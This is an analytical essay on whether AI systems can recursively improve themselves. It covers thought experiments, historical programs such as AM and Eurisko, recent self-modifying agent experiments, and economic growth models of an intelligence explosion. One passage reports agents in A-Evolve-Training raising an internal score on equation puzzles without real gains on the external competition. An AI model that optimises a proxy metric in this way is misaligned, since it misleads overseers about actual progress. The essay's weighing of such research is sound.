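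Suppose a programmer writes the source code for a compiler that produces very fast programs, but has only a poor compiler to translate it. The first copy is correct but slow. It still produces fast programs, so when the programmer runs it on its own source code, the second copy is fast. The second copy then compiles the same source code into a third copy identical to itself, and every later copy is the same. Engineers who build the GNU C compiler compile it in three stages and treat a difference between the second and third copies as a sign of a fault.

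The compiler gained speed only once by compiling itself, using methods the programmer had already written into its source code. Further gains require better source code, which an ordinary compiler can't write because it has to preserve what a program does. A program can therefore work on itself without continuing to improve, but a coding agent is different because it can write new source code.

Chiang also points out that people with very high IQs have not found a way to raise someone else's IQ from 70 to 100, which should be easier than raising a high IQ further. Perhaps only a person with an IQ of 300 could raise anyone else's, and then only to 200. That would be an extraordinary achievement, but it would not start an intelligence explosion.

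### One formula for both positions

Both examples can be written as one formula, in which ability means skill at producing a successor:

next ability = *f*(present ability)

For the compiler, *f* is constant, because any correct copy, fast or slow, produces the same output from the same source code. For the mind with an IQ of 300, *f*(300) = 200.

One function that fits Chiang's numbers is *f*(*c*) = 0.5*c* + 50. A series that starts at 300 falls to 200, 150 and 125, while one that starts at 20 rises to 60, 80 and 90. Both settle at 100, the only value for which *f*(*c*) = *c*. If instead *f*(*c*) = 1.1*c*, each system is 10 percent better than the one before it, and the series grows without limit. From a starting ability of 20, the two functions give:

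| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f*(*c*) = 0.5*c* + 50 | 20 | 60 | 80 | 97.5 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| *f*(*c*) = 1.1*c* | 20 | 22 | 24.2 | 32.2 | 51.9 | 101.1 | 216.7 |

The series that stalls is ahead for the first 16 generations, so the speed of early gains is poor evidence of whether a process will continue or stop.

In both series, each generation goes halfway from its present ability to a limit. The limit is always 100 in the first series, but in the second it is always 20 percent above the present ability, so it rises whenever the system improves. The dispute over the ceiling claim is about the shape of *f*, which here means whether better systems raise the limit on their successors.

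Shrinking gains do not prove that there is a ceiling. If *f*(*c*) = *c* + 100/*c*, every gain is smaller than the last, but ability eventually passes any level. Starting from 100, it takes about 150 generations to reach 200 and another 600 to reach 400. A critic could fairly say that such growth is too slow ever to produce an explosion, even though it has no ceiling.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* separates three quantities that affect the outcome. Recursive gain is how much a better system raises the productivity of later research. Frontier hardness is how much that productivity falls as the remaining improvements get more difficult. The third quantity, the delay before an improvement increases research ability, affects how fast the process runs in calendar time.

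The formula also treats ability as a single number, although a system can get better at its tasks without getting better at improving itself. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives a test that distinguishes the two. A system has positive recursive gain if it helps build a successor that can make the next improvement of similar size with less effort, or a bigger improvement on the same budget without knowing more about the task. These gains count as recursive self-improvement only if they continue from one successor to the next, so a rising benchmark score is not enough.

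### The thresholds of von Neumann and Turing

Von Neumann conjectured that only machines above a critical size can build machines as complex as themselves, which means that *f*(*c*) is less than *c* for simple machines and at least *c* for complicated ones. For example, *f*(*c*) = 1.5*c* − 50 has a threshold at *c* = 100. A series that starts at 90 falls to 85 and then 77.5, while one that starts at 110 rises to 115 and then 122.5. Hall reports that von Neumann called the threshold the "complexity barrier" and came to study self-replication because he was looking for machines that could cross it.

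Turing's comparison of a mind with an atomic pile is about ideas. Suppose each idea leads to *k* further ideas on average. If *k* is less than 1, a single idea leads to an average total of 1/(1 − *k*) ideas, counting itself, which is 2 when *k* is 0.5 and 10 when *k* is 0.9. When *k* reaches 1, the expected total has no limit, so a small increase in ability near that point could have a very large effect. But a mind could produce ideas forever without the ideas improving, so reaching Turing's threshold would not by itself lead to Good's series of ever more intelligent machines.

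If there is a threshold, failures by weak systems provide little evidence about stronger ones. But supporters can always place the threshold just above the latest system to fail, so the idea is testable only if they say beforehand what kind of system should cross the threshold.

### AM and Eurisko

Critics most often cite the failures of two programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Hall finds this ironic, because these programs came closer than any others to the kind of learning that researchers wanted. AM (Automated Mathematician), from the 1970s, started with about a hundred simple concepts, such as sets, and some 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb for making new concepts and judging which ones are interesting. By varying definitions and looking for patterns, it arrived at numbers, multiplication and primes. After that it found little of value. Its heuristics suited sets better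 than number theory, and it could not write new ones.

Lenat designed Eurisko to remove that limit by letting the program modify its heuristics as well. Eurisko helped design the fleets he used to win a national tournament of a space-battle game in 1981 and 1982. Lenat gave himself about 60 percent of the credit and Eurisko 40. But Eurisko also stopped making progress eventually.

Lenat and John Seely Brown gave an explanation in a 1983 paper, "Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work". AM stored each concept as a short program in Lisp, a programming language with close ties to mathematics. A small change to a short Lisp definition often produced another meaningful mathematical concept, so the language accounted for part of AM's success. Changes to longer definitions usually produced nonsense. The number of possible strings grows very quickly with length. With 20 symbols, there are 3.2 million strings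 of length five and about 10 trillion of length ten. Hall calls the result a "search-limited ceiling on complexity" and says that genetic programming, which evolves programs by mutation and recombination, has the same problem.

This is good evidence that programs can improve only so far by making nearly blind changes in a growing search space. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have learned patterns from an enormous amount of human code, so the changes they propose are much more likely to work. How far they can improve may depend on how good those proposals are.

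### Hall's case for and against the bootstrap fallacy

Hall asked whether there is a level of ability at which a learning system can go on improving itself without limit. Hall called this property universality and distinguished it from speed, because a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a person might still be unable to form some concepts.

The case against universality begins with animals. Crows, dolphins and chimpanzees all learn, but each species has a clear limit, and chimpanzees will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI. People also pass through fixed phases of learning, and nobody experiences runaway self-improvement. In 2007, AI programs that learned from experience could not learn outside a predefined area, and general programs "learned" only when people programmed them.

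A more theoretical argument concerns inductive bias, the tendency of any learner to favour some explanations over others. A strong bias makes learning fast but narrow, while a system with a weak bias could in principle learn almost anything, but too slowly for problems of realistic size. On this argument, any learner fast enough to be useful must be limited in what it can learn.

On the other side, Hall cited the mathematician Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction, which can find any regularity in a string of symbols. No computer can carry it out exactly, but nothing seems to prevent better and better approximations. Hall also drew encouragement from living cells, which Klainerman used as a warning. No factory can reproduce itself, so someone who had never seen a cell reproduce might conclude that nothing can.

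Evolution provides a closer parallel to AM. More complex organisms have more possible variations, so evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. It didn't, so Hall inferred that something keeps narrowing the search as complexity grows, and that programmers might be able to copy it. Hall also argued that humans must have crossed some mental threshold, since they share almost all their genes with chimpanzees but have achieved far more.

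Hall found the argument from the scientific community the most compelling. A single scientist has limited memory and a limited lifespan, and may get stuck in one way of thinking. The community can try many biases until one fits, and it has repeatedly replaced its basic theories. Hall saw no upper bound on what it can learn. If engineers can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them, which could be universal even if no single machine is.

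This is a strong reply to anyone who infers from one machine's limits that all machines have a ceiling. It does not prove that science has no ceiling, since science has existed for only a few centuries. The scientific community also keeps receiving new instruments, measurements and people, so it is much more like a research loop than a program rewriting itself in isolation. Hall's answer to the problem of bias also requires a community whose members differ, but a thousand copies of one AI model have the same training and may all miss the same things.

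Hall did not expect a sudden takeoff, arguing that unlimited feedback requires a whole community of AI systems at the level of research scientists. Hall also expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. That prediction now looks wrong. Chen and colleagues cite a report that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's merged code by May 2026.

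### STOP

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, used a language model in place of AM's nearly blind changes. They began with a short program called an improver. It takes another program and a scoring function, asks the language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is a program too, the researchers could run it on itself:

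*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*)

Here *I*ₜ is the improver after *t* rounds and *L* is the language model, which never changes. An improver's score *û* is the average score of the programs it improves.

The main test was a puzzle about strings of ten binary digits. Each string is labeled according to whether the digits in certain hidden positions include an odd number of 1s. A few labels are wrong, and a program has to predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4 as the language model, average performance on unseen examples rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. GPT-4 rewrote the improver to use various search methods, including one that keeps a list of the best attempts and builds on several of them.

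An improver that had been through four rounds also did better than the original on five tasks not used in its development. On 3-SAT puzzles it scored 75.1 percent, compared with 21.2 percent for the original. On a problem about assigning facilities to locations, the score rose only from 20.6 to 22.1 percent. The system had therefore become better at improving other programs, but it is less clear whether it had also become better at improving itself. Zelikman and colleagues note that the first does not guarantee the second.

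With weaker models, the same loop lowered scores. GPT-3.5 started at 65 percent, above GPT-4's 61, but its average fell over the rounds, and only 3 of its 25 runs gained at least 3 percent. Mixtral, an open model, declined more slowly. GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable ideas but wrote faulty or oversimplified code for them. When most proposed changes made the code worse, the loop could also select an improver that returned its input unchanged, which ended all progress. A capability threshold would explain why scores rose with GPT-4 and fell with the two weaker models, but three models are too few to establish one.

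### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept the Gödel machine's idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaced the proofs with tests. The system starts with one coding agent built around a frozen language model, whose weights never change. In each round, a parent agent studies records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new agent then takes a programming test and, if it can still edit code, joins an archive of all working agents.

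The system usually chooses parents with high scores and few offspring, but it can choose any agent in the archive, including those that look like failures. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, so a system that always built on the current leader might have abandoned that lineage. Like Hall's scientific community, the archive keeps several approaches alive at once.

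Over 80 rounds, the best score on part of SWE-bench rose from 20 to 50 percent. SWE-bench tests agents on fixing real problems in open-source software. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Most of the changes were practical, such as viewing and editing parts of a file instead of the whole file, or trying a task several times and having a model pick the best attempt.

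These changes also helped with a different model and on a different benchmark. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the evolved agent scored 59.5 percent on SWE-bench, compared with 19 percent for the original agent. An agent that evolved on SWE-bench alone scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score.

Other researchers then changed how the system chooses parents and makes edits. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its descendants' performance instead of its own score. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Mendel Gödel Machine* that earlier systems learned too little from each test because every edit responded to a single failure. Their system can also compare one agent's behaviour on two tasks, or compare agents from different lines on the same task.

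With the same starting agent, the same model and 200 test runs each, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the SWE-bench score from 68.3 to 73.3 percent, and the Mendel Gödel Machine raised it to 78.3 percent. On Polyglot, they raised the score from 50.8 percent to 77.9 and 93.2 percent, respectively. The SWE-bench test had only 60 tasks, so the three scores there correspond to 41, 44 and 47 solved tasks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could do only a few repeated runs. The larger difference on Polyglot is more convincing, and the agent that evolved there also did better on two other programming benchmarks.

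*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists the published scores of several such systems, including one called SICA that went from 17 to 53 percent. The scores are not directly comparable because the systems used different models and selections of tasks. Still, the Mendel Gödel Machine started at 68.3 percent, above the 50 percent that the Darwin Gödel Machine reached after 80 rounds. Much of that difference probably comes from a better base model, which neither system made for itself.

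### Did the agents become better at improving?

Zhang, Hu and colleagues assumed that a better programmer would also be better at improving its own code. To test whether self-modification mattered, they ran a version in which the original agent made every change. That version improved in early rounds but soon slowed, while the full system, in which edited agents made later changes, kept improving. The edited agents were therefore better than the original at making further improvements, at least on these programming tests.

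In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test of the ability to improve. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed, human-written procedure produces the instructions for self-improvement. A hyperagent combines the part that performs tasks with the part that proposes changes, and it can rewrite both. The researchers let hyperagents evolve on two tasks, predicting which scientific papers a conference would accept and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They then moved the agents to an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems.

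For this test, the researchers froze the part that proposes changes and measured how much it could improve the grading agents in 50 rounds. The median gain was zero both for the original version and for agents from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had customised for the first two tasks. The evolved hyperagents produced a gain of 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. Transferring only the part that proposes changes gave almost the same gain, 0.62, while transferring only the part that performs tasks gave 0.10. The hyperagents had added, among other things, a record of past performance and a memory of what had worked.

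This is the clearest evidence among these systems that a program can become better at improving programs. However, part of the 0.63 gain may come from learning to format answers correctly. All the grading agents started at or near zero, and the original one did because its answers were in the wrong format.

The evidence that such gains build on one another is much weaker. In a longer test, where hyperagents could keep rewriting themselves for 200 rounds, those with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. The experienced hyperagents had also reached 0.63 in only 50 rounds with the improving part frozen. Earlier self-improvement seems to have given them a head start on this task, but not a clearly higher final level.

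*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes an "ignition test" of the same question. The researchers used an agent produced by one self-improvement loop to drive a new loop, and compared it with the human-designed agent that had driven the original. Each agent drove three runs of 50 steps, and their average results were similar, with the human-designed agent slightly ahead. Three runs each are too few to show which agent was better, but the new one was not obviously worse.

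### A-Evolve-Training

The systems described so far all edit the software around a fixed model. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers adjust the model's parameters to improve its behaviour. The system worked for several weeks on a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model and entered it in a public competition on logical puzzles. People prepared the initial software and then did not intervene until the final submission.

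In each of four rounds, eight AI agents started from the same software and worked separately. One repeated the standard training to measure how much scores varied by chance. Each of the other seven explored a different kind of change, such as a new mixture of training data. They wrote code, started training runs, fixed faults and tested the resulting models. Another agent then used the results to rewrite the instructions for the next round, which included the best settings so far and a list of failed ideas.

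The competition score rose from 0.80 to 0.82, 0.84, 0.85 and finally 0.86, with the gain per round falling from 0.02 in the first two rounds to 0.01 in the last two. The system ranked eighth among roughly 4,000 entries, and the best human entry scored 0.87.

In the third round, the system's internal score jumped from 0.84 to 0.93, mostly because the agents had found ways to do well on equation puzzles, but its external score, from a competition, barely moved. When the agents gave those puzzles less weight, the internal score on them fell but the competition score did not. The fourth-round instructions therefore asked for changes that might lower the internal score while raising the competition score.

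In an earlier design, specialised agents built on one another's unfinished work, and unnoticed variations accumulated along with the improvements. Shi and colleagues therefore made the final system return to the original software and base model every round and carry forward only written instructions and findings. The system accumulated knowledge about how to train this model, but the models it trained did not become the agents in the next round. The result comes from a single campaign on one benchmark. They also ran the system on models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters, but had no human results for comparison.

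### What the systems could not change

| | STOP | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents | Mendel Gödel Machine | A-Evolve-Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Could change** | The improver's code | The agent's tools, instructions and workflow | The same, plus the procedure that proposes changes | The agent's tools, instructions and workflow | Training data, training code and search instructions |
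| **Base model** | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Restarted from the same model each round |
| **Goal** | Fixed: better scores on chosen tasks | Fixed: better programming scores | Fixed: better scores on chosen tasks | Fixed: better programming scores | Fixed: a better competition score |
| **Evaluator** | Fixed scoring function | Fixed benchmark tests | Fixed tests and test procedure | Fixed benchmark tests | Fixed tests, but the system could change how it used the internal score |
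| **Search space** | Programs that call the same model | Agent code; people set the rules for choosing parents | Agent code; people set the rules for choosing parents in the main tests | Agent code; people set the rules for choosing parents and comparisons | Training methods that start from the same software |
| **Computing power** | Capped model calls and running time | 80 rounds | 80 to 200 rounds | 200 test runs and 24 edits | Four rounds of eight agents |

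In all five systems, people chose the goal, the evaluator and the amount of computing power. This supports the dependence claim as a description of the experiments, but it does not show that the systems needed people to make those choices, because the researchers often kept parts fixed for safety or to make results comparable.

### Why the gains slowed

Large, easy improvements tend to come early. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a related system whose agents share their experience, and lists the changes that led to its best SWE-bench agent. The first four added 10, 10, 22 and 10 percentage points. The last three, successive versions of an editing tool, added 1, 5 and 2. *CoEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark in which language models act as researchers improving AI agents, similarly reports that the first new version usually accounts for most of the gain, and that the models have trouble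 using feedback on an already improved agent to improve it further.

A frozen model limits what better software can do. If the model cannot diagnose a difficult bug, a better editing tool will not help much. The same model also has to generate the next change to the software. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent improved when it was given a newer model, so the old model caused at least part of its plateau.

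Sometimes progress slows because the benchmark leaves little room for improvement. An agent that solves 93 percent of the Polyglot tasks can gain at most another 7 points. A-Evolve-Training finished one point below the best human entry, so its slower progress may reflect the difficulty of the remaining puzzles as much as a weakness in the loop.

Small gains are also harder to detect. If an agent solves 75 percent of tasks in the long run, its score on a random test of 60 tasks will typically be off by about 5.6 percentage points, so a real gain of one point is hard to distinguish from chance. Reducing the typical error to half a point would take about 7,500 tasks. *Group-Evolving Agents* estimates that SWE-bench runs already cost about $13,000 each, so a system may stop finding improvements because the tests needed to detect them are too expensive. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) lists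 rising validation costs, diminishing returns and limited computing power among the constraints on long-term growth.

Most of these causes come from something researchers held fixed for the experiment, so a stalled program is weaker evidence of a permanent ceiling. In terms of the formula, the systems were approaching a limit they could not raise. A test of whether better systems raise the limit would need a loop that produces a better base model and then uses that model to do the next round of research. The Darwin Gödel Machine used its improved agents to make further improvements but could not train a new model, while A-Evolve-Training could train a better model but never used it as a researcher.

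## The strongest case for recursive self-improvement

The strongest case for recursive self-improvement relies on a research loop in which AI systems do a growing share of AI research, while computing power, data and experimental results keep arriving from outside. No system in the loop has to understand itself or change its own code, so the case does not depend on self-editing programs, which have mostly stalled. Chen and colleagues describe automated AI research in similar terms, with improvement building up from one system to the next rather than within a single one.

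Early discussions often featured a "seed AI", a small program that understands and rewrites its own source code. Soares and Bensinger, in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, say that the argument never depended on such a program, and that its important conclusion was that sufficiently capable AI would improve far beyond people. One reader objected that the seed AI was more than an illustration, because Soares and Bensinger's own institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, had once planned to build one, but the argument works without it whatever the founders intended.

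### The premises

The case has four premises:

1. AI systems can produce research results that their builders did not already have. The origination claim would defeat this premise.
2. Better AI systems than the present ones are possible, and the research loop can find and recognise them. The ceiling claim would defeat this premise if the ceiling were close to present systems.
3. Better AI systems contribute more to the research that produces their successors. The ceiling claim would defeat this premise too, if the original design limited how useful later systems could be as researchers.
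4. The loop keeps receiving enough computing power, data and experimental results. None of the three claims would defeat this premise, but a shortage of chips, electricity or money could.

If all four are true, recursive self-improvement follows. Two stronger conclusions each need another premise:

5. For progress to accelerate, each improvement must help later research more than it hurts by using up an easy idea. A low ceiling would defeat this premise, but so would ordinary diminishing returns.
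6. For the loop to run without people, AI systems must also be able to set the goals, judge the results and contribute the ideas. The dependence claim would defeat this premise.

Even if the dependence claim is true, therefore, AI systems could do most of the work of improving their successors, and progress could accelerate.

The mathematical results of late 2026 are good evidence for premise 1. The evidence for premise 3 is weaker, because experiments with hyperagents and similar systems covered only a few rounds of improvement on narrow tasks. Most serious debate about an intelligence explosion concerns premise 5.

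### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers's 2010 version of Good's argument uses three levels of intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is that, unless a disaster or a decision prevents it, AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+.

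The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't produce a genius by getting better at it. Copying a human brain into a computer isn't obviously extendible either, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm and extend the training. Present AI systems come from machine learning, so this part of the argument applies well to them.

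The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each successor is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, intelligence grows without limit. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent above the starting point.

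Chalmers gives three ways the thesis could fail: intelligence may have an upper limit close to the human level, gains may diminish, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. He thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped just short of an upper limit. He answers the objection about diminishing returns by arguing that small differences in design ability can have large effects, since Turing helped to create the computer and an average person creates nothing comparable. But this is only one example, and both people could draw on the same science and engineering.

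The thesis only has to hold for one kind of system, for enough generations to reach the level in question. The argument also doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. Chalmers restates it using any ability, such as programming, that grows along with the ability to create systems that have it. Other abilities would also improve if they depend on that one, though how closely they do is an open question.

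After a talk at Berkeley, a teacher in the audience offered Chalmers a parody of Good's argument. In the parody, a superteacher is someone who teaches better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers suspects that the parody fails because a teacher who is 10 percent better does not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and because the pupils' brains limit what they can learn. AI developers, by contrast, can change the network and give it more computing power as well as better lessons. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone does not establish that an explosion will happen.

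The paper attracted 26 commentaries. Chalmers wrote in reply that the argument may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

### Yudkowsky on reinvested intelligence

*Intelligence explosion microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats recursive self-improvement as a form of investment. Computing power and better algorithms produce cognitive labour, which can be used to make larger, faster or better-designed minds. Yudkowsky calls the gain "returns on cognitive reinvestment". The process grows only if each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of the same size, as in Turing's comparison with an atomic pile.

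Yudkowsky looked for evidence in human evolution, the growth of computing power and the progress of chess programs. Natural selection took our ancestors from roughly chimpanzee-level abilities to those of modern humans in a few million years, apparently without each gain taking longer than the last. Natural selection itself did not improve as brains did, so Yudkowsky expected even better results from a process in which improved minds design the next ones. The evolutionary comparison suggests that returns on brain design did not fall steeply over that range, but it provides little evidence about present neural networks.

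Yudkowsky also proposed that each side write down its return-on-investment curve, so that history could show it to be wrong.

### The replies of Hanson and Chollet

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. Hanson argued that progress comes from many small innovations spread across the whole economy. Firms buy, copy and adapt one another's ideas, so one project is unlikely to leave everyone else far behind. Soares and Bensinger, who disagree with Hanson, summarize his view as "The power is in the culture".

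In a 2008 article, "Economics of the Singularity", Hanson noted that farming and industry had each made the world economy grow much faster, and suggested that machines able to replace human workers could cut its doubling time to between a week and a month. Hanson's argument counts against a single AI overtaking the rest of the world by itself, but not against a research loop spread across many companies, which would satisfy the premises just as well.

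Hanson also told Chalmers that the conclusion was too weak to matter, since rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually lead to far greater intelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that IQ scores have risen by about 3 points a decade. At that rate, three centuries would add 90 points, well short of AI++.

The AI researcher François Chollet attacked the idea more directly in a 2017 essay, "The implausibility of intelligence explosion". Chollet argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so a better brain alone achieves little. No individual has ever designed anything more intelligent than themselves. Civilisation might do so, but only through the work of many people over generations. Chollet added that science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better tools for making more of them, yet it has needed exponentially more people and money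 to keep progress roughly constant.

Chollet's points about bodies and culture are weaker against a research loop, because the loop draws on shared knowledge, tools and experiments, as Hall's scientific community does.

The history of science is better evidence against an explosion, because it suggests that ideas get harder to find. But scientific discoveries have rarely created more scientists, whose numbers grew mainly because societies trained and paid more of them. If AI systems do the research, a discovery that halves the computation needed to run them doubles the number of researchers that the same chips can support. An explosion would depend on whether this workforce grows fast enough to make up for the harder problems.

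### The growth model

Economists who study this question usually start from a model that Charles Jones developed in 1995 for innovation in general:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*b*) *L*^*a*

Here *A* is the level of AI software, for instance how much an AI system can do with a given amount of computing power, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it rises. *L* is the amount of research labour, *a* measures how much extra labour helps, and *b* measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If *a* is less than 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, for example because they duplicate one another's work.

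If *b* were zero, a research staff of fixed size would improve the software by the same percentage every year. If *b* is 1, the same staff adds the same absolute amount every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Companies can make up for this slowdown by hiring. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025.

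Now suppose that AI does all the research. With a fixed stock of chips, the amount of AI labour rises in proportion to the software's efficiency, so *L* can be set equal to *A*:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*b*+*a*)

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *A*^(*a*−*b*). This rate rises as the software improves if *a* is greater than *b*, and falls if *a* is less. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(*b*−*a*) times as long as the one before. With *b* = 1, that factor is about 0.87 when *a* = 1.2 and about 1.23 when *a* = 0.7.

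### Fading, steady and accelerating improvement

These small differences add up. If *b* is 1 and the first doubling takes one year, the model gives:

| | *a* = 0.7 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling takes | 1.23 years | 1 year | 0.87 years |
| Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) take | 30 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |
| Twenty doublings (about a millionfold) take | 273 years | 20 years | 7.2 years |
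| Outcome | Fades | Continues steadily | Accelerates |

When *a* is 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 7.7 years. No real quantity can become infinite, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) notes that growth in finite systems normally slows long before such a point and follows an S-shaped curve. It adds that nobody knows when automated AI research would slow in this way.

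Even when *a* is 0.7, improvement has no ceiling in this model. If the first doubling takes one year in both cases, ten doublings take 30 years with feedback from AI labour and 1,023 years with a human staff of fixed size.

Progress accelerates if *a* is greater than *b*, which is possible even if *a* can't be greater than 1, as many economists assume. With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.5, each doubling takes about 0.93 times as long as the last.

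The proportionality thesis does not determine which outcome occurs, because it covers only how much better each successor is than the system before it. The growth model covers how long each improvement takes. If each generation is 10 percent better than the last but takes twice as long to build, progress slows even though the thesis holds.

Researchers estimate the ratio *a*/*b* by comparing past growth in software efficiency with past growth in research effort. If both tripled every year, the ratio is 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists central estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Most of the ranges around these estimates include 1, so the historical data don't establish whether fully automated research would accelerate.

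### Computing power as a second input

The simple model includes only the thinking part of research. AI researchers also have to run experiments, which often means training an AI system on many chips. If a company suddenly had a million excellent AI researchers but no extra chips, most of the researchers might have to wait to run their experiments.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing power, companies respond by using σ percent more computing power per worker. Labour and computing power are substitutes when σ is greater than 1 and complements when it is less than 1.

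Economists often represent this with a formula that combines computing power *K* and labour *L* into research effort *F*. If the two have equal weight,

*F* = (½*K*^*r* + ½*L*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of *K* times *L*. If computing power stays fixed at 1, adding labour raises research effort as follows:

| Labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
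|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

With σ at 0.5, no amount of labour can more than double research effort. With σ at 2, labour can raise it without limit.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) applies this to a loop in which AI supplies the labour and the stock of chips is fixed. If σ is greater than 1, growth explodes when *a* is greater than *b*, as before. If σ is 1, labour has only part of the weight in research effort, so *a* multiplied by that weight has to be greater than *b*. If σ is less than 1, growth explodes only if *b* is negative, which means that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a human staff of fixed size could then cause an explosion without AI.

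They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The price of computing power fell sharply relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives σ = 2.58, so extra researchers could easily make up for scarce computing power, perhaps by choosing experiments more carefully.

The other estimate assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models, because small experiments can mislead. As those models grew, the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages. Counting experiments instead of raw computing power gives σ = −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

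Whitfill and Wu do not know which version is right, and the data are weak. They had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training in every year, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, which could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research and development computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. The error in the ratio would matter little if it were the same every year, but nobody has shown that it was.

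AI researchers might also learn to make better use of small experiments. If a trial with a thousandth of the computing power reliably predicted the result of a full-sized one, the same chips could support a thousand times as many informative experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed factor of a thousand doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. If better AI systems kept raising the factor, computing power would become less of a bottleneck.

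The stock of chips isn't fixed either. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year and investment in hardware about 2.5-fold. With a threefold annual gain in algorithms, this multiplies effective computing power by roughly 10 a year. The strongest case allows the loop to use this added hardware. Better AI systems can also bring in revenue and investment to pay for more chips, although Cunningham and colleagues expect this feedback to be slower than feedback through software.

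### Estimates from 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, helped produce the economic analysis by Cunningham and colleagues. In a July note, two of its researchers avoided the term "recursive self-improvement" because people define it so differently (METR, 2026). They asked instead whether there is a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

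The full analysis includes a rough test of whether such an acceleration has begun. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Progress sustains itself if

(return to research) × (research effort gained per point) × (points gained from better algorithms) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research at about 1, so doubling research effort eventually doubles the efficiency of the algorithms. They put the last term at about 6.5, which means doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort again, so each point must make research about 15 percent more productive.

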